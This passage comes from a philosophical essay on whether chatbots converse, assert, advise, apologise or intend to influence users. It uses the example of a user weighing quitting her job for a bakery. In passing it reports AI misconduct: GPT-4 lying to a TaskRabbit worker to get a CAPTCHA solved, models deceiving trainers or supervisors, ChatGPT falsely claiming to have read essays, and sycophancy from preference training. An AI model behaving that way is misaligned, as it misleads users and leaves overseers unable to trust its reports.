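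This result is strange, and we can avoid it without attributing beliefs to the chatbot. As Connolly states it, the first condition does not require this particular hearer to do the presuming. If Maya leaves her sister a sarcastic voicemail and her sister deletes it unheard, the message was still sarcastic. A person can probably hint to a chatbot in the same way, if they think it can produce a reply that fits the hint.

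The puzzle is harder to avoid when the apparent hint is in the chatbot's reply. Suppose the chatbot writes, "Some people like to have a year's savings first," and Maya takes this to mean that she is not ready to resign. On Grice's account, the chatbot implicated this only if it believed she could work it out. A theorist who denies that the chatbot has beliefs must therefore say that Maya inferred a hint that the chatbot did not give, even though the reply may still lead her to put off resigning.

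Connolly considers several solutions. One is to argue that chatbots have something that works like belief, and another is to find simpler capacities that could play the same role in the theory. A third comes from the philosopher Fintan Mallory, who suggests that users knowingly treat the output as if someone had said it, as people do with characters in a game of make-believe. Connolly does not choose between them, and claims only that any theory of conversation built on beliefs and intentions needs more work to cover chatbots.

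How well models handle implied meaning is a separate question, and the evidence on it has changed since 2023. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes great progress but cites 2024 tests in which models' scores varied widely between tasks and were well below human scores overall. It adds that memory, tools and image processing are probably changing this. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) reports that models still struggle to cooperate in Grice's sense when the two partners know different things. Better scores would make the puzzle more pressing, because the theory would have more successful hints to explain.

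### Answering for what one says

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, agrees with Denis about most of the facts but reaches nearly the opposite verdict. Monti draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who talk to reach an understanding make three kinds of claim that others can challenge: that what they say is true, that it is appropriate for them to say it, and that they are sincere. If a friend wrote "Your plan is strong. Go for it", Maya could ask whether the plan is strong, whether it is appropriate for the friend to give such advice, and whether the friend means it.

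Monti argues that a chatbot cannot vouch for any of the three, because it has no experience of the world against which to check the truth of its output, no place in a community that would make its advice appropriate, and no inner states to be sincere about. The argument about truth is weaker now that some chatbots can search the web and could look up rents in Maya's street, but searching doesn't give a chatbot a place in a community or inner states. Monti concludes that chatbots are "linguistic machines", which perform impressively in conversation without being communicative agents.

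Even if chatbots are not communicative agents, they affect people who are. In Habermas's view, people work out what they need and want partly by talking to others, in words that carry values. If a careers website instructs its chatbot to describe staying in a job as "playing it safe" and leaving as "backing yourself", Maya may come to see her own caution as timidity. A friend who used those words might drop them after hearing her objections. The chatbot can criticise its own vocabulary well if she asks, but its instructions stay the same, and she may not know that anyone wrote them. Monti worries about this lopsided influence, and so must accept that something can affect people without being a communicative agent.

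*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari 2025) focuses on what the parties to a conversation owe each other. Grice was attracted to the idea that conversation is something like a contract. Almotahari imagines asking a lost-looking stranger at a station, "Do you need help finding something?" The stranger says yes and begins to explain, but Almotahari cuts in to say that the question was just curiosity and to wish the stranger good luck. This is rude because the offer created an obligation to listen.

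Cooperative speakers, on this view, have "discursive respect" for each other, meaning that they are disposed to give proper weight to what their partner wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. Within a joint undertaking, this respect must be mutual, because someone who receives it without returning it is mooching. Almotahari argues that a person who walks away while a friend is in mid-sentence owes the friend an apology or an explanation, but owes a chatbot nothing for closing the browser tab during its reply. If the chatbot had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it respect in return. Since they owe it none, it does not have discursive respect for them and is not a cooperative speaker.

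Some people feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares this to the discomfort some players feel when a video game rewards them for hurting a virtual dog, even though they know no dog is suffering.

Another possible explanation of the browser tab is that the chatbot is reliably disposed to serve Maya's purposes, but she owes it nothing because interrupting it does no harm. Almotahari would answer that a disposition that creates no obligations is not respect in the relevant sense. Almotahari also suggests, without claiming to prove it, that present models lack the kind of vulnerability that would create obligations. That answer is consistent, but it means the argument shows at most that Maya and the chatbot are not partners who can treat each other unfairly. The chatbot's replies could still take account of what she wants.

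Some human exchanges also fail to meet the Gricean standard for conversation. Almotahari accepts that talk with very young children falls short, because adults manage the exchange and do not expect fair terms. Most parents would still say that they have conversations with their three-year-old.

### A book, a phone menu, ELIZA and a chatbot

The differences between the criteria are clearer when one applies them to things other than chatbots. ELIZA, an early program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, matched patterns in what a user typed and filled in a template. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, and might answer "I am unhappy" by asking how long the user had been unhappy. The verdicts below are judgments, and one could decide some of them differently.

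| Criterion | Book | Phone menu | ELIZA | Current chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses a partner | Readers in general | Whoever calls | The user | The user |
| Relevant to what the person has just said | No | Within the options offered | Sometimes | Usually |
| Takes up earlier contributions | No | Key presses only | Mostly the latest message | Much of the exchange |
| Builds a shared topic | Only in the reader's head | No | Barely | Yes |
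| Either side can redirect | No | Along prepared branches | Slightly | Yes |
| Mutual belief about what was meant | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Communicative intention behind the words | The author's | The company's | None for a particular reply | Disputed |
| Someone answers for the words | The author | The company | Nobody | Not the chatbot |

Responding to a person is not enough to make an exchange a conversation. A caller who presses 3 on a phone menu changes what comes next, but nobody would call that a conversation. Feeling that one is in a conversation is not enough either. Okada recounts that ELIZA's users often believed it was human or treated it as if it were. Connolly observes that chatbots built before language models could take turns in a shared language but soon became repetitive or stopped making sense. ELIZA therefore meets Denis's criteria a little and current chatbots meet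 them well, with no obvious point between them where real conversation begins.

A chatbot can reply to everything Maya writes, but it is doubtful whether anyone meant any of its replies. A book is nearly the opposite, because it cannot reply to its reader, but a person meant what it says, put a name to it and can be questioned about it. People who call the exchange with the chatbot a conversation focus mostly on the features in the upper rows of the table, while people who reject that label focus mostly on the lower rows. It seems reasonable to say that Maya had a conversation in Denis's interactional sense but not in the sense that Monti and Almotahari describe.

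### Influence without conversation

Maya's twenty messages could have influenced her even if they were not a conversation in any sense. *The Jungle* led its readers to demand food safety standards, although the book could not reply to them. Conversation may make influence stronger, which researchers can test by comparing a chat with a fixed text, but it is neither necessary for influence nor enough to guarantee it.

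Whether anyone gave Maya their word depends on the lower rows of the table. A friend who tells her that her plan is strong vouches for it. If the bakery fails because the rent was far too high, she can ask the friend why they said so, and the friend owes her an answer. If she asks the chatbot the same question, it will probably apologize and explain clearly what was wrong with the plan. But unless some person or company had agreed to take responsibility for its replies, nobody gave her their word that the plan was strong.

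## Whether a chatbot performs speech acts

When a friend sends Maya "Go for it", the words have a meaning, and the friend advises her by sending them. If a chatbot produces the same words, they might have their usual meaning even if the chatbot hasn't advised anyone. Whether the text has meaning is therefore a separate question from whether the chatbot performs a speech act by producing it. People who call chatbots parrots may be denying either.

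Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, distinguishes three kinds of act using the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka", which means that the dog barks. Someone who knows no Swahili except that the first word is a noun and the second a verb can utter the sentence, and a Swahili speaker can then say whether it is true. Austin called such an utterance a phatic act. A person who utters the sentence knowing what it means performs a locutionary act, and one who also vouches for its truth performs an illocutionary act. An actor who speaks the line on stage knows what it means but does not vouch for its truth. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of the letters would not contain words, because grammar had no part in producing the pattern. Green argues that chatbots perform at least phatic acts, since their output is sensitive to grammar, and leaves open whether they do anything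 more.

### Whether the text means anything

The sceptical argument starts from Grice, who hoped to explain what words mean through what speakers mean by them. Later philosophers went further and made intention decide which word a person has used. In "He noticed a weird racket in the closet", the word could be the one for a noise or the one for sports equipment. On David Kaplan's view, the writer's intention settles which it is. The argument about chatbots then runs:

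1. Words have meaning on a given occasion only if someone produces them with a communicative intention.
2. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.
3. Therefore, the words that chatbots produce have no meaning.

Mallory (2023) notes in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define linguistic meaning in terms of communicative intention, which builds the first premise into their definition. In 2021 Bender and other colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" and argued that a reader who finds meaning in the text these models produce is under an illusion.

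The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever avoid the conclusion by denying the second premise, holding that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić instead deny the first premise, which they think is false of people too. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says "rats" instead of "cats". The answer is wrong, and the contestant loses the point. If words needed the right intention to have their meaning, the answer would be meaningless instead of false. Or suppose a doctor accidentally texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message meant for a child at school. If the nurse goes ahead with a patient's test, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the message.

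A defender of the first premise could answer that the contestant and the doctor did intend to say something, and that their slips depend on normal speech for their meaning. Stone and Stojnić therefore also explain what determines which word a speaker has used, without appealing to intention. When people speak, an unconscious process selects an item from a mental store of words and sometimes selects the wrong one, as when someone says "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket". The speaker has still used the word "bat", because the process selected that item, and the item's history leads back through other speakers to whoever coined the word.

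Something similar happens in a language model. During training, the algorithm separates the model's internal representations of "racket", moving some closer to "tennis" and "serve" and others closer to "din" and "banging". The trained model draws on one group or the other when it produces the word, and both come from human uses in the training text. A wave that leaves the shape of "Spain" in the sand doesn't select between meanings, and the shape it leaves doesn't come from human uses of the word.

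Words also get their meanings from conventions, and some philosophers hold that only a being that could choose to do otherwise can follow a convention. Stone and Stojnić think the output only needs to conform to the conventions, as a chess program makes real moves without intending to obey the rules.

They also argue that critics of chatbots need the text to have meaning. When Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading the essays it had praised, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word". It had not retrieved them. Critics would naturally call the reply false, but meaningless text cannot be false. Someone who accepted the sceptical argument could say only that the text tended to give readers a mistaken belief. That description is clumsy but could still be correct, so the quiz and doctor examples are better evidence against the first premise.

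Stone and Stojnić's theory of how words get their identity is contested, but the conclusion that a chatbot's sentences have linguistic meaning does not depend on all of it. Green reaches the same conclusion from the much weaker claim that chatbots are sensitive to grammar, and points out that a sentence can have linguistic meaning without speaker meaning. It seems safe to say that "Your plan is strong" on Maya's screen meant that her plan was strong. Stone and Stojnić deliberately leave open whether a chatbot itself means or asserts what its sentences express.

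### The case for chatbot assertion

According to *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025), general discussions of language models tend to argue that the models cannot perform speech acts at all, or that they can perform only assertions. To assert something is to state that it is so, as a friend does by writing "Your plan is strong". In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) examine what they call the thesis of chatbot assertion, which holds that chatbots can make assertions and that some of their current output already consists of them. They give three reasons for taking this thesis seriously.

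Informing people is arguably part of what chatbots are for. Developers adjust them to give accurate answers, and people keep using them because the answers are accurate often enough. Many philosophers think that assertion aims at truth, and output with this function aims at truth in a way. But this reason for counting output as assertion applies better to a question about train times than to Maya's question. If preference training made "Your plan is strong" likely because raters enjoy praise, the function of that sentence was to please her.

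Chatbots also seem to switch between speech acts, such as asking, warning, recommending and telling stories. People complain when a chatbot invents a court case in answer to a legal question, but not when it invents one for a detective story. The complaint assumes that the answer presented the case as real. Similarly, *The Polite Liar* (2025) discusses a model that outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. It treats the sentence as an assertion, with the commitments that assertions carry, and criticizes the model for having no grounds for it.

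The last reason is that chatbots, unlike talking clocks, respond to challenges much as people do after asserting something. They usually defend a statement when a user questions it, give reasons for it, avoid contradicting it in the next sentence and withdraw it when the user shows that it is wrong.

Williams and Bayne also find the objections weighty. Asserting something seems to require understanding it, and a system trained on text may not understand "red" or "love". Assertion also seems to require the ability to believe or disbelieve what one says, and the intention to say it. On Grice's account, it requires thoughts about the hearer's thoughts as well. Assertion also has rules, and it is doubtful whether they apply to a chatbot.

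Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whose argument Williams and Bayne discuss, develop the objection about rules. They hold that only something we can sanction for breaking the rules can assert. We can track a chatbot's credibility, and training may make the chatbot sensitive to our judgments. But losing credibility is a sanction only if it is bad for the speaker, and Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for a chatbot. They compare the chatbot to a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and recalibrates itself after enough presses. The thermometer adjusts in response to these reports, but nobody would conclude that it asserts the temperature.

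### Speaking for the company

On one compromise view, a chatbot asserts things on somebody else's behalf. The philosopher Philip Nickel illustrates this with a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is her father's. If chatbots work like this, their output can contain real assertions even if they have no beliefs, because the beliefs and the responsibility belong to the company behind them.

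Williams and Bayne object that there is usually nobody in the father's position. The father knew what he wanted his daughter to ask for, but nobody at the company had any view about Maya's bakery. The account is more plausible when an organization has endorsed whatever its system produces. In an example from Green and Jan Michel, a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. A driver who receives one has been fined by the police, even if no officer read the notice. But most people use general-purpose chatbots, whose makers have not endorsed every reply.

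Their other objection applies even to the police. Someone who reads out a prepared statement is only a channel for its author. A press officer who answers questions freely also makes their own assertions about what the employer thinks, and so needs the understanding and beliefs that ordinary assertion requires. If a chatbot is like the reader, the account leaves out the flexibility that made chatbot assertion plausible, and if it is like the press officer, all the objections still apply.

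This second objection seems weaker than the first. A company could adopt a chatbot's replies as its own, however flexibly the chatbot produced them, just as people sign letters that others have drafted. Adopting the replies would raise the question of what the company is responsible for, but it would not show that the chatbot had asserted anything.

### Playing along

Mallory offers a different compromise, in which chatbot text is literally meaningless but *fictionally* meaningful. The idea comes from Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. In a game of make-believe, real objects serve as props that direct the players to imagine things. If an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience is supposed to imagine a dagger, regardless of what the banana's grower intended. In the same way, a string of text can direct a user to imagine that someone has asked a question or made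 a claim, although nobody has.

Mallory's main evidence is a new reading of a famous story about ELIZA, a pattern-matching program from the 1960s. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that even short exposure could cause delusions in normal people. Mallory replies that if the secretary had believed the program was a person, she would presumably have thought she was among the first humans to meet a new form of life, and might have worried about switching it off at night. More likely, she was typing about private matters and did not want a colleague watching. She could have confided in the program without believing it was a person, just as people cry at plays without believing that anyone has died.

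The theory also has to explain how people learn real facts from chatbots. Walton distinguished games played for the sake of the story from games played to learn about or describe the world. Someone who says the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot uses a pretense to give directions. Mallory thinks that asking a chatbot for the capital of Burkina Faso is similar. The user imagines asking and being told, and if the system is reliable, learns that the capital is Ouagadougou. People use pocket calculators in the same way when they "ask" them for sums.

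Williams and Bayne think the comparison with calculators counts against the theory. Mallory sees no deep difference between a calculator and a chatbot, only that a chatbot is a more convincing prop, as characters in modern video games are more convincing than Pac-Man. Williams and Bayne think chatbots are closer than calculators to human speakers in substance as well as in appearance. They can point to evidence that doesn't depend on what users imagine. In a 2024 study, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of activity inside two language models that tracked whether statements were true. When they shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

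Make-believe plausibly describes what many users do, but it is mainly an account of users, not of the chatbot. If Maya takes the chatbot's advice at face value, she is not pretending. Mallory accepts that some people are mistaken about what they are dealing with. And if the chatbot can make assertions, a user who treats them as mere pretence is also mistaken.

### Toddlers and proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots are "proto-asserters". A toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" is doing something like telling you about a zoo visit. But the toddler may have only a vague idea of what a zoo is, a limited understanding of what you know and no concern for being seen as reliable. Children acquire these abilities gradually, so Williams and Bayne see no reason to expect a sudden moment when they begin to assert things. A child who can take a few unsteady steps is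 similarly somewhere between a non-walker and a walker.

They argue that the objections to chatbot assertion mostly show that chatbots partly have the relevant features. A blind person can partly understand "red" through its connections with other words, and a text-trained model may do the same. Many models now also process images and sound. The patterns that Marks and Tegmark found behave somewhat like beliefs. In their view, a thermometer is not a proto-asserter because it cannot explain or defend its readings and has none of the other features.

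Green and Michel doubt that it makes sense to talk of performing a speech act to some degree, since one has either promised or not. Their point is convincing for promises, where someone may need to know whether there is a promise to keep, but less so for telling. A parent whose child says "zoo!" can learn where the child has been without deciding whether to call it an assertion. Williams and Bayne allow that later discoveries about how models work could overturn their verdict on present chatbots. They defend more firmly the claim that the ability to assert comes in degrees.

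### No causes, no minds, no speech acts

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), argues for a flat no. Unlike many sceptics, Tiehen takes no position on whether language models have intentions. The claim is that they cannot have intentions *about other minds*, which speech acts require. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Language models cannot learn or understand what causes what.
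2. A theory of mind, the ability to explain behavior by beliefs, desires and other mental states, is a theory about causes.
3. So language models have no theory of mind.
4. Performing a speech act requires an intention, or at least an objective, concerning the hearer's mental states.
5. So language models cannot perform speech acts.

The first premise is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's conclusion that no system can get from correlations to causes unless it starts with some assumptions about causes, and standard language models start with none. Church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, show that the chance of rain on any day was 71% higher when the church there had held prayers for rain within the past month. The prayers may have worked, but the economists who studied the records think that long droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. Both explanations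 predict the same correlation, so the records alone cannot decide between them. They differ about what would happen if someone intervened by praying for a reason unrelated to drought, such as to get tomorrow's softball game cancelled. In Pearl's notation, P(rain | prayer) can be higher than P(rain) even if P(rain | do(prayer)), the probability of rain under such an intervention, is not.

The second premise is a common view in psychology. We explain Joanna's crying by saying that she is in pain, and understanding "pain" partly means knowing its causes and effects. Tiehen supports the fourth premise with an analysis based on work by the philosopher P. F. Strawson. On this analysis, someone asserts that it is raining when they utter a sentence with that meaning and have a communicative intention, in Grice's sense, to make the hearer believe it. Someone with no concept of belief or intention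 cannot have such an intention. Tiehen grants that a chatbot's words have their conventional meaning, and that the argument may fail on theories of speech acts that do not require thoughts about thoughts.

#### Testing the first premise

Tiehen assumes Pearl's view, so the evidence on it matters. Some recent work supports Tiehen. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes language models' difficulty with causal reasoning to training data that covers what happened but not what would have happened otherwise. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) evaluates how their counterfactual reasoning fails. But models that reason badly about causes may still be able to learn to do it. *Better Think Thrice* is subtitled *Learning to Reason Causally with Double Counterfactual Consistency*, a project that could not succeed if no language model could learn about causes.

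The premise also fits current training poorly. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) concerns simulated causal systems, in which one can change a variable and see what follows. Even ordinary preference training involves a kind of intervention, because the model produces a reply and receives a score that depends on it. This is closer to learning by acting than to learning from records, though it mainly teaches the model which replies get high scores.

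Training text also contains much more than correlations. People write that droughts cause prayers, and they describe experiments. Pearl's result shows that a learner who has only figures for prayer and rain cannot work out the causal relation between them. It does not cover a learner who has also read the economists' explanation. Tiehen would answer that the model learns only how the word "cause" goes with other words. That may be true, but it is a claim about the difference between using a word and understanding it, and Pearl's mathematics does not establish it.

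#### Testing for a theory of mind

Language models do well on tests of reasoning about minds. In one study that Tiehen cites, GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about sixth-order thoughts (what I know that you believe that I want you to imagine, and so on), compared with 82% for people. Tiehen replies that the models might do this without a theory of mind. Children have to infer other people's pains because they cannot see them, but the word "pain" appears in text, and a model can learn which words tend to surround it.

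*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) gives this reply some support. It tested twelve models on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence could be true, but it is absurd to assert because asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it. The models largely recognized the oddness and mostly accepted that it disappears when a pupil is reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. Adding the worksheet raised acceptance by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned step by step before answering and by 40 when they did not. For an ordinary sentence, the increases were 6 and 15 points.

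Zheng and colleagues then asked each model what Robin could say in various states of mind and, separately, what state of mind Robin could be in after saying various things. The two sets of answers did not match as they should if the model were working out Robin's thoughts. Some models named the philosopher G. E. Moore, who discovered the paradox, in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. However, a philosophy student might also answer by remembering Moore. The study also included only one proprietary model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and the other eleven were open-weight.

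Tiehen also argues that a system with a theory of mind would use it all the time, to plead, bargain, threaten and lie, and finds the evidence for this "very underwhelming". Tiehen's main examples are from early 2023. In one, GPT-4 told a TaskRabbit worker that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a test designed to keep out machines. Tiehen accepts that regular lying in pursuit of goals would be strong evidence of a theory of mind, and that a 2024 study of models apparently deceiving their trainers is relevant. Developers have since reported more cases of AI agents misleading the people who supervise them, which weakens this part of the argument.

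Tiehen's argument does not establish its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. The first premise is too strong, and a weaker one, that language models are unreliable about causes, would not show that they lack a theory of mind.

### Apologies

Apologies are a harder case for defenders of chatbot speech acts. In *Chatbot apologies* (2025), Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz told Microsoft's Copilot that one of its earlier answers had cost the user $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that", understood how frustrating this could be and wanted to "help make things right".

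Magnus and colleagues argue that this was at most a rote apology, like a bank's recorded message to callers on hold. They compare such replies with the fullest kind of apology, which the philosopher Nick Smith calls categorical. In a categorical apology, the person accepts responsibility for the wrong, feels sorrow or guilt, and commits to not repeating it, among other things. Few human apologies have every feature on Smith's list, so falling short of it does not prove that Copilot failed to apologize.

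Their stronger argument is that an apology requires more than the ability to assert facts about the world, even if chatbots have that ability. The speaker must have a first-person attitude to what they have done, and be able to take responsibility and decide to act differently. A chatbot may apologize just because a user complains, whether or not it made a mistake, and its next answer may be better without any such decision.

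Mallory's appeal to make-believe does not help with apologies. Maya can pretend that a chatbot has told her the average rent for a shop, then check the figure and use it, but if she pretends that it has apologized, she learns nothing beyond the pretense. Magnus and colleagues allow that this could change if chatbots apologized only for real mistakes, and more profusely for serious ones. The apology would then be a useful signal, like a warning light, but the chatbot would still not have taken responsibility.

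Some of their points depend on how chatbots currently work. Several of their examples are from 2024, and memory features can already carry a correction into later sessions. But the central objection remains, because better memory would not make a chatbot responsible for a wrong.

### Advice and encouragement

In the bakery reply, "Your plan is strong" has the form of an assertion and "Go for it" has the form of a directive. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) explains that directives are all meant to influence what the hearer does, though a command is more forceful than a request. *DRInQ* (2026), which sorts speech acts to test language models, lists advising as a directive alongside ordering and requesting.

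Showing that a chatbot can assert would therefore not show that it can advise. Williams and Bayne's point about function supports the idea that some chatbot text has the function of informing people, but such text need not also have the function of getting them to act. Their other two reasons apply better to advice. Chatbots seem to switch into recommending, and if Maya asks why she should go for it, the chatbot will give her reasons. By Williams and Bayne's standards, the reply might count as proto-advice, though they do not make that claim.

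Make-believe also works better with advice than with an apology. Maya can imagine that an adviser has told her to resign, and then look at her savings and rent to judge whether resigning really is a good idea.

Cousens's proposal in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games* would make it easier for the reply to be advice in the full sense. Cousens starts from the problem that someone who receives a job offer by email often cannot tell whether a person or a language model wrote it. If an offer requires an intention in the writer, the recipient cannot tell whether there has been an offer. Cousens proposes that what an utterance does should depend on how it changes the "conversational score", a running record of where the exchange stands, rather than on the speaker's intention or the hearer's recognition of it. "Go for it", coming after Maya's question, could then be advice whatever went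 on inside the chatbot. Cousens accepts that this means giving up some received views about speech acts. It may also mean that people can perform them unintentionally.

The content sense of "encourage" does not depend on who is right. Suppose a friend means to text "Go for it" to a brother who is thinking of running a marathon, but sends it to Maya by mistake, just after she has asked about the bakery. The friend did not encourage Maya to resign, but the message, as anyone would ordinarily understand it in that conversation, urged her on. The chatbot's reply can encourage her in the same way even if nobody performed the act of encouraging. Mallory holds that the chatbot's text is literally meaningless, but could still say that it urges Maya on within the make-believe.

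So a journalist who has seen only the transcript can write that the reply encouraged Maya to leave her job. But a journalist who writes that the chatbot *advised* her to leave, in the sense that a friend would, takes a side in the dispute over whether chatbots perform speech acts.

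## Whether a chatbot can intend to change someone's mind

The argument that chatbots cannot persuade anyone relies on the premise that they have no intentions. Whether that is true depends on what an intention is and which intention we mean. A friend who wrote "Your plan is strong. Go for it" might have intended to answer Maya's question, to cheer her up or to get her to resign. A chatbot could have one of these intentions without the others, and only the last is an intention to change what she does.

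Philosophers also use the word "intentionality" to mean the way mental states are about things, which is different from intending. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) uses this definition, following the philosopher John Searle. Maya's fear of debt is about debt, but she does not intend to get into debt. Similarly, something inside a language model could be about bakeries without the model intending anyone to open one.

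Some intentions would be too minimal to show that a chatbot intends to change someone's mind. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that speakers may need only a general, mostly unconscious intention to belong to a linguistic community in order to refer to things with words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that speakers often need more specific intentions to settle what an ambiguous word refers to, and that language models cannot have them. But even if a chatbot intended to use "bakery" as other English speakers do, it would not follow that it intended Maya to open one.

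### Intention as commitment

Suppose Maya decides on Monday to resign on Friday. On Tuesday she turns down a project at work that starts next month. For the philosopher Michael Bratman, this kind of commitment distinguishes an intention from a wish. Someone who intends to do something stops considering options that conflict with it, even though one of them might have turned out better. People have limited time to think, so they cannot keep reconsidering every decision.

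*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) turns a similar idea into a measurement, an "intention quotient" calculated from an agent's behavior. An agent is committed to a goal if, from some point on, its quotient stays high unless the agent believes that it has reached the goal or no longer can. In Maya's twenty-message exchange, a committed chatbot would keep steering her towards resigning, whatever she wrote about rent and savings, until it believed that she had resigned or that it could no longer get her to.

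Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have commitments like this. Preference training pushes a model towards replies that score highly, and a model can produce the best-scoring reply each time without staying committed to any outcome. The scores also apply to the wording of replies rather than their meaning, so a reward model might give higher scores to replies that begin with "Yes", whichever answer comes next. The scores reflect the combined preferences of crowd workers who have never met Maya, so a reply can score well without changing anything in her mind.

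This is a good reason not to treat the reward score as an intention towards Maya, but a weaker reason to think that the trained model has no intentions. Developers use the reward model during training, and the software does not normally use it while Maya is typing. A system's aims, if it has any, can also differ from the score that shaped it. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, but someone saving up for a bakery intends to open one, not to leave descendants.

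A guessing game described in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives more direct evidence. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but the model only produces answers that fit the earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. Maya could regenerate the chatbot's reply to her in the same way. If half the versions told her to go for it and half told her to wait, the chatbot had not settled on getting her to resign before it began to reply.

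Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot could avoid this problem by recording its aim in a monologue hidden from the user. Some models now write out step-by-step reasoning before they reply. If the reasoning in Maya's case included "Encourage her to resign, and mention savings only if she asks", the reply would depend on that note, much as what Maya does on Tuesday depends on what she decided on Monday. Stone and Stojnić answer that in such "thinking" models the same reward model still guides the choice of text, only with added constraints. But an earlier step that constrains later ones is much of what Bratman means by commitment. On his account, a chatbot that writes a plan and follows it is therefore closer to intending something than one that produces two sentences straight away.

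### Intention as what predicts behavior

The philosopher Daniel Dennett focuses instead on how an observer explains a system's behavior. His "intentional stance" is the strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals, which for some systems is the most effective way to predict and explain what they do (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, 2026). Someone playing against a chess computer, for example, does better to assume that it wants to win than to study its code.

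Some philosophers, called interpretationists, hold that if attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to something explains its behavior well, it really has those states. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, contrast people, whose behavior this strategy explains well, with apples, whose behavior it doesn't. They argue that language models can use new names to refer to things, and that this is easier to explain by attributing these states to the models than by describing their internal workings. If they are right, anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

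Shanahan (2024) is more cautious in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. He regards the remark that ChatGPT "knows you're a computer scientist" as speaking loosely, though it is natural and easier than saying that the model's parameters make one string likely to follow another.

In Maya's case, it is useful to ask which intention would predict the chatbot's replies. Suppose she writes, "I've decided to stay in my job." If the chatbot intended her to resign, we should expect it to object. If it intended to please her, we should expect something like "That sounds like a sensible choice." Preference training tends to produce sycophancy, so the second reply seems more likely from a chatbot with no special instructions. On Dennett's approach, we might then have reason to say that the chatbot intended to please Maya, but not that it intended to change her mind.

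Other accounts of belief and desire also tend to allow that AI systems can have them. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to be achieved or as rankings of such states. It finds good reasons to say that many AI systems have both by these definitions. It treats the question as largely empirical, partly because having beliefs might help a model to predict text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, conclude that many philosophical accounts allow language agents, which are programs that use a language model to make and carry out plans, to have beliefs and desires. One exception may be psychofunctionalism, which defines mental states by their roles in human psychology, so a system that works very differently inside may not qualify.

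A model could represent Maya's resignation without being disposed to bring it about, so Goldstein and Levinstein treat dispositions to act as a separate question in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They think there is still much to debate about whether language models have the beliefs and desires involved in making complex plans.

### From answers to intentions

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that chatbots have intentions. They start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT answers questions. Answering a question is a speech act, and a speech act is an action. Anything that acts has intentions that guide its actions, and anything with intentions has goals. They conclude that ChatGPT has both.

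They claim that answers are strong evidence of a mind, not that answering questions is all there is to having one. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that Jones is the murderer, although an innocent person could in principle be standing there. In the same way, they argue, an imaginary machine that gives good answers without understanding anything does not undermine the evidence from real conversations with ChatGPT.

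Cappelen and Dever also explain where a chatbot's goals could come from. A heart has the function of pumping blood because evolution kept hearts that did it well. Training likewise keeps network settings that score well and changes those that score badly. Cappelen and Dever see no good reason to think that evolution could create aims but training could not. They reject the objection that a model has only the goals its trainers gave it, since parents also instill goals in children. A chatbot can also choose a goal when someone asks it to. For example, given a chess position, it can choose whether to play to win or to lose, and then play accordingly.

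Critics will object to the first step because people thought that ELIZA understood them too, and Freire and colleagues suggest that better performance might strengthen this effect. Cappelen and Dever reply that hundreds of millions of people have judged that ChatGPT answers them, and that these judgments should count for more than philosophers' reactions to imaginary cases. But these people are mostly judging from the text, and a system trained on human writing would produce text that leads people to this judgment whether or not it had intentions. The number of people who agree therefore adds less support than it would if they had judged on different grounds.

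Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that the chatbot intended Maya to resign. A waiter who recommends the soup when asked intends to answer the question, and may not care what the customer orders. Cappelen and Dever attribute to chatbots the deeply entrenched goal of helpfully answering users' questions. A chatbot with that goal could intend to give Maya a helpful answer without having any aim concerning her job.

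### Fixing the outcome in advance

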